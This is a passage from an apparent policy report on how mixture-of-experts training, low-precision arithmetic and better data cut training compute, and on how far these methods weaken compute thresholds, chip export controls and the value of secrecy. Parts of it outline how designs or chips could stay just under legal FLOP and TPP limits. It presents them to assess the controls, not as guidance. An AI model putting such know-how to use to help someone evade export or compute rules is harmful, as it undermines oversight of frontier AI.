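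Researchers have disagreed about whether the gain grows with scale. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage fades in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the study's fixed dataset, because sparse models need more text than dense ones to perform at their best. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) considers when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave its exponents unchanged. In those cases the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

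The evidence is firmer for small models. Li and colleagues ran more than 2,000 experiments and found no benefit from mixture of experts in models with 10 or 20 million active parameters, but a consistent one from 50 million upward. When they trained the smallest models on much more text, those models behaved like the 50-million-parameter ones, so the benefit seems to depend on a minimum amount of compute rather than a minimum model size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) counted mixture of experts among the methods that work best at large scale, although the underlying study did not test it. These findings can both be true, because the method pays off most in large training runs but a researcher with a few chips can confirm that it works.

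Sparse models may also need more varied text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which covers models with up to 8.5 billion parameters, reports that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when the training data repeats. These multipliers would therefore overstate the gain for a developer with little data.

The saving shrinks more when measured in chip time. At Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that sparser models reached a lower error for a given number of operations throughout the range they tested. But on a simulated cluster of 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts more finely raised the time per operation by as much as 2.7 times. If a slowdown similar to the 1.7-fold one applied at Ant Group, the sevenfold saving in FLOP would be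 about fourfold in chip time.

### Larger and sparser open models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have moved further in this direction. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and its router chooses eight of 384 experts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B chooses four of 128. The same survey explains that developers cannot keep adding experts indefinitely because, once each expert receives too few tokens per training step, reducing the number of operations no longer saves time.

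*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors to DeepSeek-V3. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek kept the basic design but changed the scoring function and removed the limit on how many servers a token can be sent to. It also added experts to the first few layers, where a fixed rule assigns each token to experts according to the token's identity.

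By the usual estimate, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate leaves out post-training and some of the computation for attention, so the true total may be above the threshold. A dense model of the same size would have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same text, which would also exceed California's threshold.

### What is public and what may still be private

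Mixtures of experts were more than two decades old when Shazeer and colleagues adapted them to large networks in 2017. Their models used an older architecture than the transformer and had up to 137 billion parameters. A model with 4,096 experts achieved 24 percent lower perplexity than dense models that did about the same arithmetic per word. It also beat the best published result for an equal number of passes through the training data, using 6 percent as much computation. The paper described uneven load, small batches and slow connections between devices as the main obstacles. Google researchers published transformer versions in 2020 and 2022 and compared the effects of activating different numbers of experts.

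The leading American companies then became more secretive. OpenAI left the model's size and architecture out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the company did not publish the design of its later o1 and o3 models either. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that American firms had pulled back from sharing their most advanced research as the cost of computing grew. Chinese companies, short of chips, have relied heavily on mixtures of experts and released detailed technical reports with their models. The DeepSeek-V3 report includes the routing equations, the size and number of the experts, the balancing rule and the communication schedule.

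Secrecy can no longer protect the idea of sparse mixture-of-experts training or a complete working design. A leading developer may still know how to keep much sparser models stable, which settings work best in its largest training runs, and how to write faster code for its own chips. Some of these details probably matter little. Li and colleagues found that a wide range of load-balancing settings gave nearly the same quality. They also found that a shared expert slightly harmed their models, whereas Tian and colleagues found that a small one helped. In both studies, the number and size of the experts mattered far more.

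Engineering knowledge is likely to be worth more. Sarkar and colleagues point out that two designs of equal predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed, and they published their method for choosing between them. A secret of this kind would help its owner get more out of a limited number of chips, but it would not reduce the training compute counted toward a legal threshold.

### The barrier it weakens

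Mixture-of-experts training weakens compute thresholds the most, because they count operations and ignore memory and communication. It weakens chip controls less, because a developer needs fewer operations but still needs enough memory for all the inactive parameters and fast links to the experts on other chips. American export rules measure chips mainly by processing speed and no longer by link speed, so they are strictest about the resource that this method saves. However, the licensing policy of January 2026 also takes memory bandwidth into account.

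Memory is a tighter limit for a small group. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, the planned changes to them and the running averages that guide those changes. The group could therefore train a model of at most 80 billion total parameters, about an eighth as many as DeepSeek-V3, unless it moved some data to slower storage, which would lengthen training.

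## Low-precision arithmetic

Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation in a training run faster by storing numbers in fewer bits, so a developer can do more training in the same time with the same chips. It leaves the number of operations roughly unchanged, unlike mixture-of-experts training, which reduces it. Much of the method is hard to hide because it depends on number formats that designers build into their chips.

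### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits and mantissa bits. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a value between that power and the next. Extra exponent bits widen the range between the smallest and largest numbers the format can hold. Extra mantissa bits improve precision by narrowing the gaps between neighboring numbers.

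Developers moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and then to 8-bit (*FP8-LM*, 2023). The usual 16-bit format is BF16. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined two 8-bit formats on behalf of Nvidia, Arm and Intel, and named them after the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits they use. The 4-bit format is named the same way.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest positive value | Largest value | Next value after 1 |
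|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | below 10^−38 | about 3 × 10^38 | 1.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.000015 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.002 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

In 4 bits, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Chips process shorter numbers faster for two reasons. Circuits that multiply short mantissas take up much less of the chip, so designers can fit in more of them. The links between memory and processor also carry twice as many numbers per second when each number is half as long. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the company's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as BF16 numbers. They multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the newer GB300.

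### What keeps training stable

Most of the numbers in a model are far too small for the 4-bit format, so the software scales them up first. It groups them into blocks and picks a scale for each block that maps the largest number to 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale is 0.005. Another number in the block, 0.011, then becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. If the block also contained an outlier of 3, the scale would be 0.5, and 0.011 would round to zero.

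Small blocks limit the damage from an outlier. DeepSeek, which trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8 bits, used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the numbers passing between layers) and for every 128-by-128 square of parameters. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16, each with its own 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per number. MXFP4, a rival open format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats, MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to reach the same loss.

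Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products. DeepSeek's engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of the running total during 8-bit multiplication. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2 percent. They fixed this by moving the partial total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

Some numbers have to stay in a longer format throughout training. In E4M3, a parameter equal to 1 cannot change by less than about a tenth, so rounding would erase thousands of tiny corrections. Nvidia and DeepSeek therefore kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and made the lower-precision copies from it. This limits the memory saving. Training under Nvidia's recipe still takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a group with 16 H100s still cannot train a model with more than 80 billion parameters.

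Certain layers are also too sensitive for 4 bits. Nvidia's 2025 study recommends four measures:

1. Keep about 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, mostly the last layers.
2. Before calculating the changes to the parameters, mix the input numbers in groups of 16 with a random transformation, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. Applying it to both sides of a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.
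3. Scale the parameters in 16-by-16 squares, so that they round to the same values when the model makes a prediction and when the software works out the corrections.
4. Round the corrections at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80 percent and 3 with a probability of 20 percent, so the errors average out.

Removing any one of these from a 12-billion-parameter run made the result worse.

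### Results in 8 and 4 bits

In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues simulated 8-bit training by rounding the inputs to 8 bits and then doing the arithmetic in longer formats. A model with 175 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 6.68, compared with 6.65 for 16-bit training. The simulation showed that 8-bit training could preserve quality, but it could not show how fast such training would run.

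Later studies used real low-precision arithmetic. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia and partner institutions, compared 4-bit recipes and combined the best parts of each. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest 4-bit run Nvidia knew of, which produced an open-weight mixture-of-experts model.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Bits | Extra loss |
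|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tests, 2024 | about 16 billion and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | 8 | under 0.25% compared with 16 bits |
| Nvidia's 2025 study | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 4 | under 1% for most of the run and just over 1.5% at the end, compared with 8 bits |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4 | under 1.2% compared with 16 bits |
| Agrusa and colleagues, sparse model | 32 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 4 | under 0.81% compared with 16 bits |
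| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 4 | under 0.4% on average compared with 16 bits |

The last figure is probably too low. Nvidia took copies of the 4-bit model at three points in training, continued each in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. It did not train a second 550-billion-parameter model entirely in 16 bits. In the two earlier copies, the gap in loss was still slightly wider at the end than at the start. Training later became unstable, but switching to 16 bits did not fix this, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

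Closing even a small gap can take many more tokens. In Nvidia's comparison of formats, MXFP4 finished about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up. At the same rate, a gap of 0.4 percent would require about 13 percent more tokens, and a gap of 1.2 percent about 45 percent more. These figures are rough because the rate comes from a single small model, but they suggest that 4-bit training slightly increases the number of operations needed to reach a given loss.

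Test scores were less affected. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 for the 8-bit version. It scored lower in programming, 56.7 against 59.5, though Nvidia suspected noise in one of the two programming tests.

Nvidia's study gave peak chip speeds but not the speed of a whole training run, where the gain must be smaller than fourfold. If 15 percent of the matrix multiplication stays in 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, the multiplication as a whole runs 2.8 times as fast. If 30 percent of the original training time went to steps that do not speed up, such as waiting for data from other chips, and the rest went to matrix multiplication, the whole run would be 1.8 times as fast.

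Developers still differ in how far they lower precision. Nvidia trained a smaller version of Ultra, with 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens in 4 bits, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). DeepSeek reused its 8-bit framework for *DeepSeek-V4* and introduced 4-bit parameters in post-training. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes training in the open MXFP4 format. The leading closed developers have published much less about the precision they use.

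### Where fewer bits stop paying

Four bits may be close to the lowest useful precision for training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) estimated that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times as large to keep improving as expected, which would cancel the gain in speed. Its experiments covered models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. *QuEST* (2025) reported stable training with as little as one bit, but its results at 4 bits were slightly better than at 3 bits and better than at any higher precision.

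*Scaling Laws for Precision* also found that the best precision was generally independent of the compute budget. If that holds for larger models, the same number of bits would be best for a developer with little compute and a leading one, so the smaller developer could copy the leader's choice.

Long training runs may be harder to do in few bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) concluded that, at low precision, adding more training text eventually harms the model, although larger models and smaller blocks delay that point. Nvidia's runs of 20 and 25 trillion tokens suggest that the point is far off for large models trained in NVFP4. Low precision still had a measurable effect in a separate comparison of two otherwise identical smaller models, where the one trained in 4 bits had about three times as many corrections equal to exactly zero, probably because very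 small values were rounded to zero.

Average loss may also hide what a model fails to learn. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that 4-bit pretraining slows the learning of rare facts. If a dangerous capability depends on obscure technical knowledge, 4-bit training might therefore save less than the benchmark results imply.

### Compute thresholds and the export-control score

Low precision doesn't reduce the compute counted toward a threshold, because a 4-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just as a 16-bit one does. By the usual rule of 6 × active parameters × training tokens, Nemotron 3 Ultra took 6 × 55 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12, or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the count would have been the same in BF16. A developer that switches to 4 bits reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less time, because the hardware performs more operations per second. A sparse design, by contrast,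 can keep an equally capable model below the threshold.

Export controls restrict the supply of chips, and low precision lets a buyer do more training on each one. Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in the American export rules, multiplies speed by bit length, so it counts four 4-bit operations as equal to one 16-bit operation. The experiments suggest, however, that a 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one for training, wherever the lower precision doesn't significantly harm the model.

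The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to rented clusters with a total TPP of 12,000,000. The table shows what a cluster at that limit could do in a year at 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Bit length | Peak operations per second | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 3 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The last two rows are upper bounds, since some of the work has to stay in 16 bits and chips often reach a lower share of their peak speed at low precision. Even so, a renter with a good 4-bit recipe could perhaps do twice as much training as shown in the 16-bit row without exceeding the limit.

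The gain depends on the chip. The H100 and H200 have circuits for 8-bit multiplication but none for 4-bit. They can store 4-bit numbers but must convert them to a longer format before multiplying. The January 2026 licensing policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security covers the H200. It doesn't cover Nvidia's B200, which has 4-bit circuits, because that chip's TPP of about 36,000 is well above the limit. A Chinese company that buys H200s under this policy can therefore use a published 8-bit recipe at full speed but gains little speed from a 4-bit one.

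A designer might try to exploit the formula with a new chip built mainly for 4-bit arithmetic. The January policy blocks the easiest way, because it covers only products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. According to Mondaq's summary of the limits, the chip would need a TPP below 4,800, or below 1,600 if it is dense, to avoid the main controls altogether. A large chip just under 4,800 could perform almost 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second, more than the number of 16-bit operations an H100 can perform. It would still need enough memory and fast enough links to be useful for training.

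### What a developer could keep secret

Nobody can keep a number format secret while selling chips that use it, because customers need to know how the format works to write software for it. Nvidia, which profits when its customers can use the new circuits, has released the 4-bit code in its open-source Transformer Engine library. It promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to publish the model weights, training recipes and more than 10 trillion tokens of data. It released recipes with the Super and Ultra models.

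The remaining know-how would be difficult to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that valuable methods are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The four measures in Nvidia's recipe, for example, could be summarized in a few lines.

Finding such a recipe takes more work than copying it. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. When they put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training failed after more than 300 billion tokens. That failed run used about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, equivalent to nearly a month's work for 16 H100s. Publishing a recipe saves a small group much trial and error, whereas a state with thousands of suitable chips could repeat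 the experiments quickly.

A secret recipe could have given a larger advantage in the past. Nvidia, Arm and Intel published the 8-bit formats in September 2022, but more than two years later DeepSeek could still cite few successful uses in large-scale pretraining. A company that had privately worked out large-scale 8-bit pretraining in 2023 might have had up to a twofold advantage in chip speed for more than a year. A public 4-bit recipe already comes within about one percent of 16-bit loss, so a better secret one could only close that gap and perhaps move a few more layers into 4 bits. Keeping it secret would slow a rival much less than denying that rival the chips.

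## Data quality

Better training data reduces the compute needed for a given capability, because the model learns more from each operation. It helps on any chip, whereas low-precision arithmetic speeds up training only on chips with circuits that support it.

### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where many pages are copies, advertisements or lists of links. Developers improve it in five main ways:

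- They remove duplicates, so that the model doesn't spend operations on text it has already seen.
- They filter the pages with a classifier, a small program that has learned to tell useful text from ordinary text.
- They choose the mixture, meaning the shares of code, mathematics, books and other kinds of text.
- They have a language model rewrite pages, for example as questions and answers.
- They have a model generate entirely new examples, such as exercises with solutions.

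Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, introduced a benchmark for comparing datasets under controlled conditions. Their own open pipeline, known as DCLM, works as follows:

1. Download pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. Extract the text, discard pages that fail simple checks, and remove some of the duplicates. This leaves 24 trillion tokens, including many near-copies, because the pipeline does not compare every page with every other.
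3. Train a classifier. The good examples come from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of instructions and answers. The ordinary examples come from the pool itself.
4. Score every page and keep the best ones, usually until they make up a tenth of the tokens.

To build its open Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia removed near-duplicates across the whole collection and sorted the pages by quality. A language model then rewrote the worst pages once and the best ones in five styles. Of the resulting 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

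### Experiments that change only the data

Researchers at Apple measured the effect of such choices in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They trained more than 500 models, using 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP each, and compared datasets at equal compute. They also tested their own method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which ranks web pages higher if they resemble practice questions from chosen benchmarks. The multipliers below are averages over ten benchmarks, relative to unfiltered text from the same pool.

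| Selection method | DCLM pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality subset | not applicable | 1.7 |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR aimed at the same ten benchmarks | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The last row overstates the gain in general ability. On the 39 benchmarks that BETR had not targeted, its model from the DCLM pool scored 44.2, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text. The model trained on text selected by the DCLM classifier scored 46.3. A multiplier of two to three is therefore a better estimate for broad ability, though a developer who wants one narrow skill might gain more. Gains also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the DCLM pool, the classifier's multiplier was 10.2 on easy science questions and 1.0 on questions about everyday physical situations.

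Other selection methods give similar figures. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 over competing methods. Its method chooses text using a small open-weight Qwen model.

Changing the mixture can achieve much less. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of optimizing the shares of seven kinds of text. The resulting perplexities ranged from 19.66 to 20.17, against 19.71 for equal shares, so the multiplier was about 1. However, equal shares already matched the text the team used to evaluate the models.

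Rewriting seems to help more. The Apple researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from different parts of Nemotron-CC. It averaged 55.6 on the ten benchmarks when trained on the original pages and 60.6 on the rewritten ones. On the unfiltered DCLM pool, where the starting score was similar, ten times as much training added 7.3 points. At that rate, the five-point gain from rewriting is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute.

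This rough figure is probably too high. More than half of the improvement came from one multiple-choice test, MMLU, on which the model trained on original pages scored barely above chance. The rewritten text includes questions and answers, so it may have taught the model the test's format as well as the facts. The researchers did not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC, because their method cannot detect rephrased copies. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, more than six times the compute used in the test run.

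Companies that sell data have an interest in showing large gains. DataComp-LM's many contributors included staff of DatologyAI, which sells data curation, but Apple's later measurements confirm that the DCLM classifier works. The evidence from Mercor, which sells specialist training data, is weaker. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the company trained an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, raising its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16 to 27 percent. That result does not establish a particular multiplier because it includes no comparison with other data at the same compute.

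### Scale and the cost of selection

Filtering should be less strict in larger training runs, which benefit from more varied text. The Apple study found that the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep was the top 3 percent of tokens at 10^20 FLOP, and predicted that it would be 30 percent at 10^23. If the study's fitted trends continued to 10^25 FLOP, the best share would be about a fifth of the DCLM pool and more than half of Nemotron-CC. Filtering might then give a smaller multiplier in the largest runs than in these experiments.

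Wang and colleagues distinguish "advancement", where better data raises the best performance a model can reach, from "acceleration", where it lets the model reach the same performance with less data. They conclude that advancement requires a mismatch between the ordinary training data and the target task. Without that mismatch, the advantage of better data fades as training continues. Acceleration is enough for a developer that is only trying to catch up.

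Selecting data also takes compute, which reduces the gain. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) points out that a selected dataset can perform better at equal training compute but worse once the compute used for selection is counted. Suppose better data cuts a run from 100 units of compute to 50, but selecting it takes 20. The efficiency multiplier is then 100/70, or about 1.4. A developer who downloads the finished dataset avoids the selection compute and gets the full twofold saving.

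Research into data also takes a lot of compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares paraphrasing and repeating text as ways to get more out of a fixed collection. Paraphrasing worked better for small models with little data, and repeating worked better for larger models with more data. The experiments covered only these two strategies in small and medium-sized models, but they used over 250,000 hours of H100 time, which would take a group with 16 H100s nearly 1.8 years.

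### How much "algorithmic progress" is data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses this argument, and its author points out in a reply to comments that the usual threefold estimate barely reflects improvements in data, because better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed text. It improves benchmark scores much more. Better data and other advances in post-training may therefore explain part of the gap between the threefold estimate and the 6- to 20-fold estimates from benchmarks.

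A commenter on the essay observed that Gopher, a model Google DeepMind built in 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw no obvious algorithm in Gopher's published design that would explain this. The essay's author replied that Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much text from books as theirs. Nobody had trained the same model on both collections, so the comparison cannot show whether the data or an algorithm explains the result.

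Other commenters objected to separating data from algorithms, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning are useless without a method for learning from them. The essay's guess that data contributed a factor of 8 to nanochat's saving over GPT-2 also looks high for filtering alone, since the controlled experiments give a factor of about 2 to 5. Even so, data probably accounts for a substantial part of the gains that matter for catch-up.

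### Why data methods are easier to hide

Developers who release a model's weights also have to disclose its architecture, because nobody could run the model without it, but they can withhold the training text. For example, anyone can count the experts in DeepSeek-V3, but its parameters contain no list of the documents it was trained on. Its technical report also describes the router in much more detail than the data mixture.

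An outsider who knows the general method also has many choices to test. The Apple researchers kept the selection procedure the same and changed only the examples of good text. With mathematics problems as the examples, the average score was 60.4. With code from GitHub, it was 52.3, which was worse than the 56.0 from no filtering. Favoring pages that closely matched any one benchmark question, rather than pages that matched many questions moderately well, added four points. A larger classifier sorted pages more accurately but produced a slightly worse model. Such results are hard to predict, and a developer can learn them only by training models.

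But some of these discoveries are simple once someone has made them. DCLM's best choice of examples took repeated trials to find but can be described in one sentence. A rival also doesn't need to choose the same pages to get similar results. The DCLM classifier and the version of BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks agreed on only 32 percent of the pages they kept, yet the resulting models performed almost equally well.

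Open datasets limit what secrecy about web text can achieve. If a company's private data-selection method made training five times as efficient and a rival's public method made it three times as efficient, the company would have less than a twofold advantage. Secrecy could protect more when experts have written the data for a particular purpose and it is not on the web. A rival may still get some of the benefit by distilling the finished model without permission, or it may buy similar data from the same suppliers.

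### American training data in Chinese models

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI developer spends about $1 billion a year on outside data companies. These companies increasingly sell reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, building these environments takes a lot of routine programming, such as copying existing websites, so developers outsource much of it.

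Some suppliers reportedly also sell to Chinese developers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026, in Lawfare) argues that US policymakers have focused on chips and ignored these sales, which they could stop under existing law. The fullest evidence comes from Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk, as summarized by EconoTimes. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. ChinaTalk named nine companies and reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

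The $500 million figure is uncertain. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers data labeling in general. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's total budget for advanced training data at most at about 2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), so much of the reported spending may be for simpler work. China also seems to be a small market for at least one supplier, Mercor. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), citing American reports, says China provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company will open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese clients.

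The benefit of these purchases is harder to establish. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another supplier, Surge AI, played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but it published no controlled comparison. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not show that any of the reported sales included them.

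Suppliers can sell training environments and data without revealing an American developer's own methods. Epoch AI found that companies selling environments do not always know how their customers use them. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Mercor's chief executive denied helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Still, suppliers may adapt an environment for another customer or sell a standard dataset to several. Forbes reported that ready-made data could also save Chinese developers time on testing training methods. A developer can therefore lose part of its advantage through a supplier even if its own methods stay secret.

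Some suppliers and politicians want to stop sales of training data to Chinese developers. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) says that Scale AI refuses to sell to these developers and has turned down revenue as a result. Scale competes with the companies that do sell, so it would benefit from restrictions on them. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants suppliers to lose US government contracts if they help Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military.

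Chinese developers could turn to other suppliers. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was negotiating an investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that the Australian company Appen is also serving more Chinese developers. Quality is a problem in China. Some subcontractors label the first 5 percent of an order carefully and pad out the rest, according to Z Finance. Buyers have responded by testing each supplier's data and blacklisting the worst suppliers. An American ban would probably make good data more expensive for Chinese developers and delay some projects, but it would not cut off the supply.

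### The barrier it weakens

Better data weakens both compute thresholds and chip controls. If it cuts the number of training operations by a factor of 2.6, the same chips finish 2.6 times as fast, without the extra communication that a mixture-of-experts model requires.

Better data selection can also reduce memory needs. In the Apple experiments, the best ratio was about 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter, whichever selection method the researchers used. A 2.6-fold saving in compute therefore shrinks both the model and its training text by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.6. The smaller model is especially useful to a small group short of memory.

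## Who gains when a method becomes public

A developer that publishes a better training method helps rivals with less compute catch up. It also helps other leading developers, who can use the method to move further ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models both effects. The case for secrecy depends on the first effect being strong for states and groups with little compute.

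### The access effect and the performance effect

In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Chip prices determine how many operations b the money buys, and training methods determine the performance p that those operations achieve:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Cheaper chips improve the first function and better methods improve the second, so secrecy about methods affects only the second. An improvement in either has two effects:

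- The access effect: over time, a given capability takes less investment, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: over time, a given investment yields more capability, so the largest spenders also move ahead.

Developers that spend heavily on compute reach new capabilities first, even when everyone has the same methods. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, three developers each have a fixed amount of compute, and each year a new method cuts the compute required by a factor of ten.

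| Developer | Training compute | Reaches the capability if all methods are public | Reaches it if the leader keeps the first method secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 FLOP | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Second developer | 10^25 FLOP | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Small developer | 10^24 FLOP | Year 3 | Year 4 |

The leader reaches the requirement first because it starts closest to it and gains as much from each method as anyone else. When the small developer reaches the requirement in year 3, the leader has 10^29 FLOP of effective compute and may already have found something more dangerous.

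In the last column, the leader still benefits from the performance effect of the first method but withholds the access effect from others. Both followers reach the capability a year later, and the leader's advantage over the second developer grows from tenfold to a hundredfold in effective compute. The capability appears just as early as before. Secrecy therefore does not prevent accidents or misuse by the leader, and it leaves one company alone with the capability for longer. It does extend the time between a capability's discovery and its reproduction by developers with fewer resources. Heim and Pilz call this the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Governments can use that time to prepare defenses.

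Pilz and colleagues note that leaders' budgets also grow. AI companies' investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which widened the gap between leaders and other developers. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up.

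Some dangerous models may also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which 16 H100s could perform in under five hours. If a specialized biological model of that size became dangerous, compute would hardly limit who could train it, so keeping efficient training methods secret would do little to slow its spread.

### Methods that work better at large scale

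The example above assumes that a method has the same multiplier for every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption on language models of up to 29 million parameters. They trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one token at a time, and compared them with transformers at a range of sizes. They also compared a modern transformer with an early one that lacked several later improvements.

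The modern transformer's efficiency multiplier over the LSTM was 7.9 at a modest target for prediction error and 29 at a stricter one, so its advantage grew with scale. Later improvements to the transformer, such as better ways of encoding word order, helped by about the same factor at every size. The improvements also overlapped, so the combined gain, including the move from LSTMs, was 7.9, while multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7.

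The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a total multiplier of 3,360 over LSTMs:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute between parameters and text according to the Chinchilla findings contributed 3.7. OpenAI's earlier rule put too much of any extra compute into parameters, a mistake that costs more as models grow.
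- Everything else contributed 2.6.

The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had followed OpenAI's rule, which is uncertain for many models.

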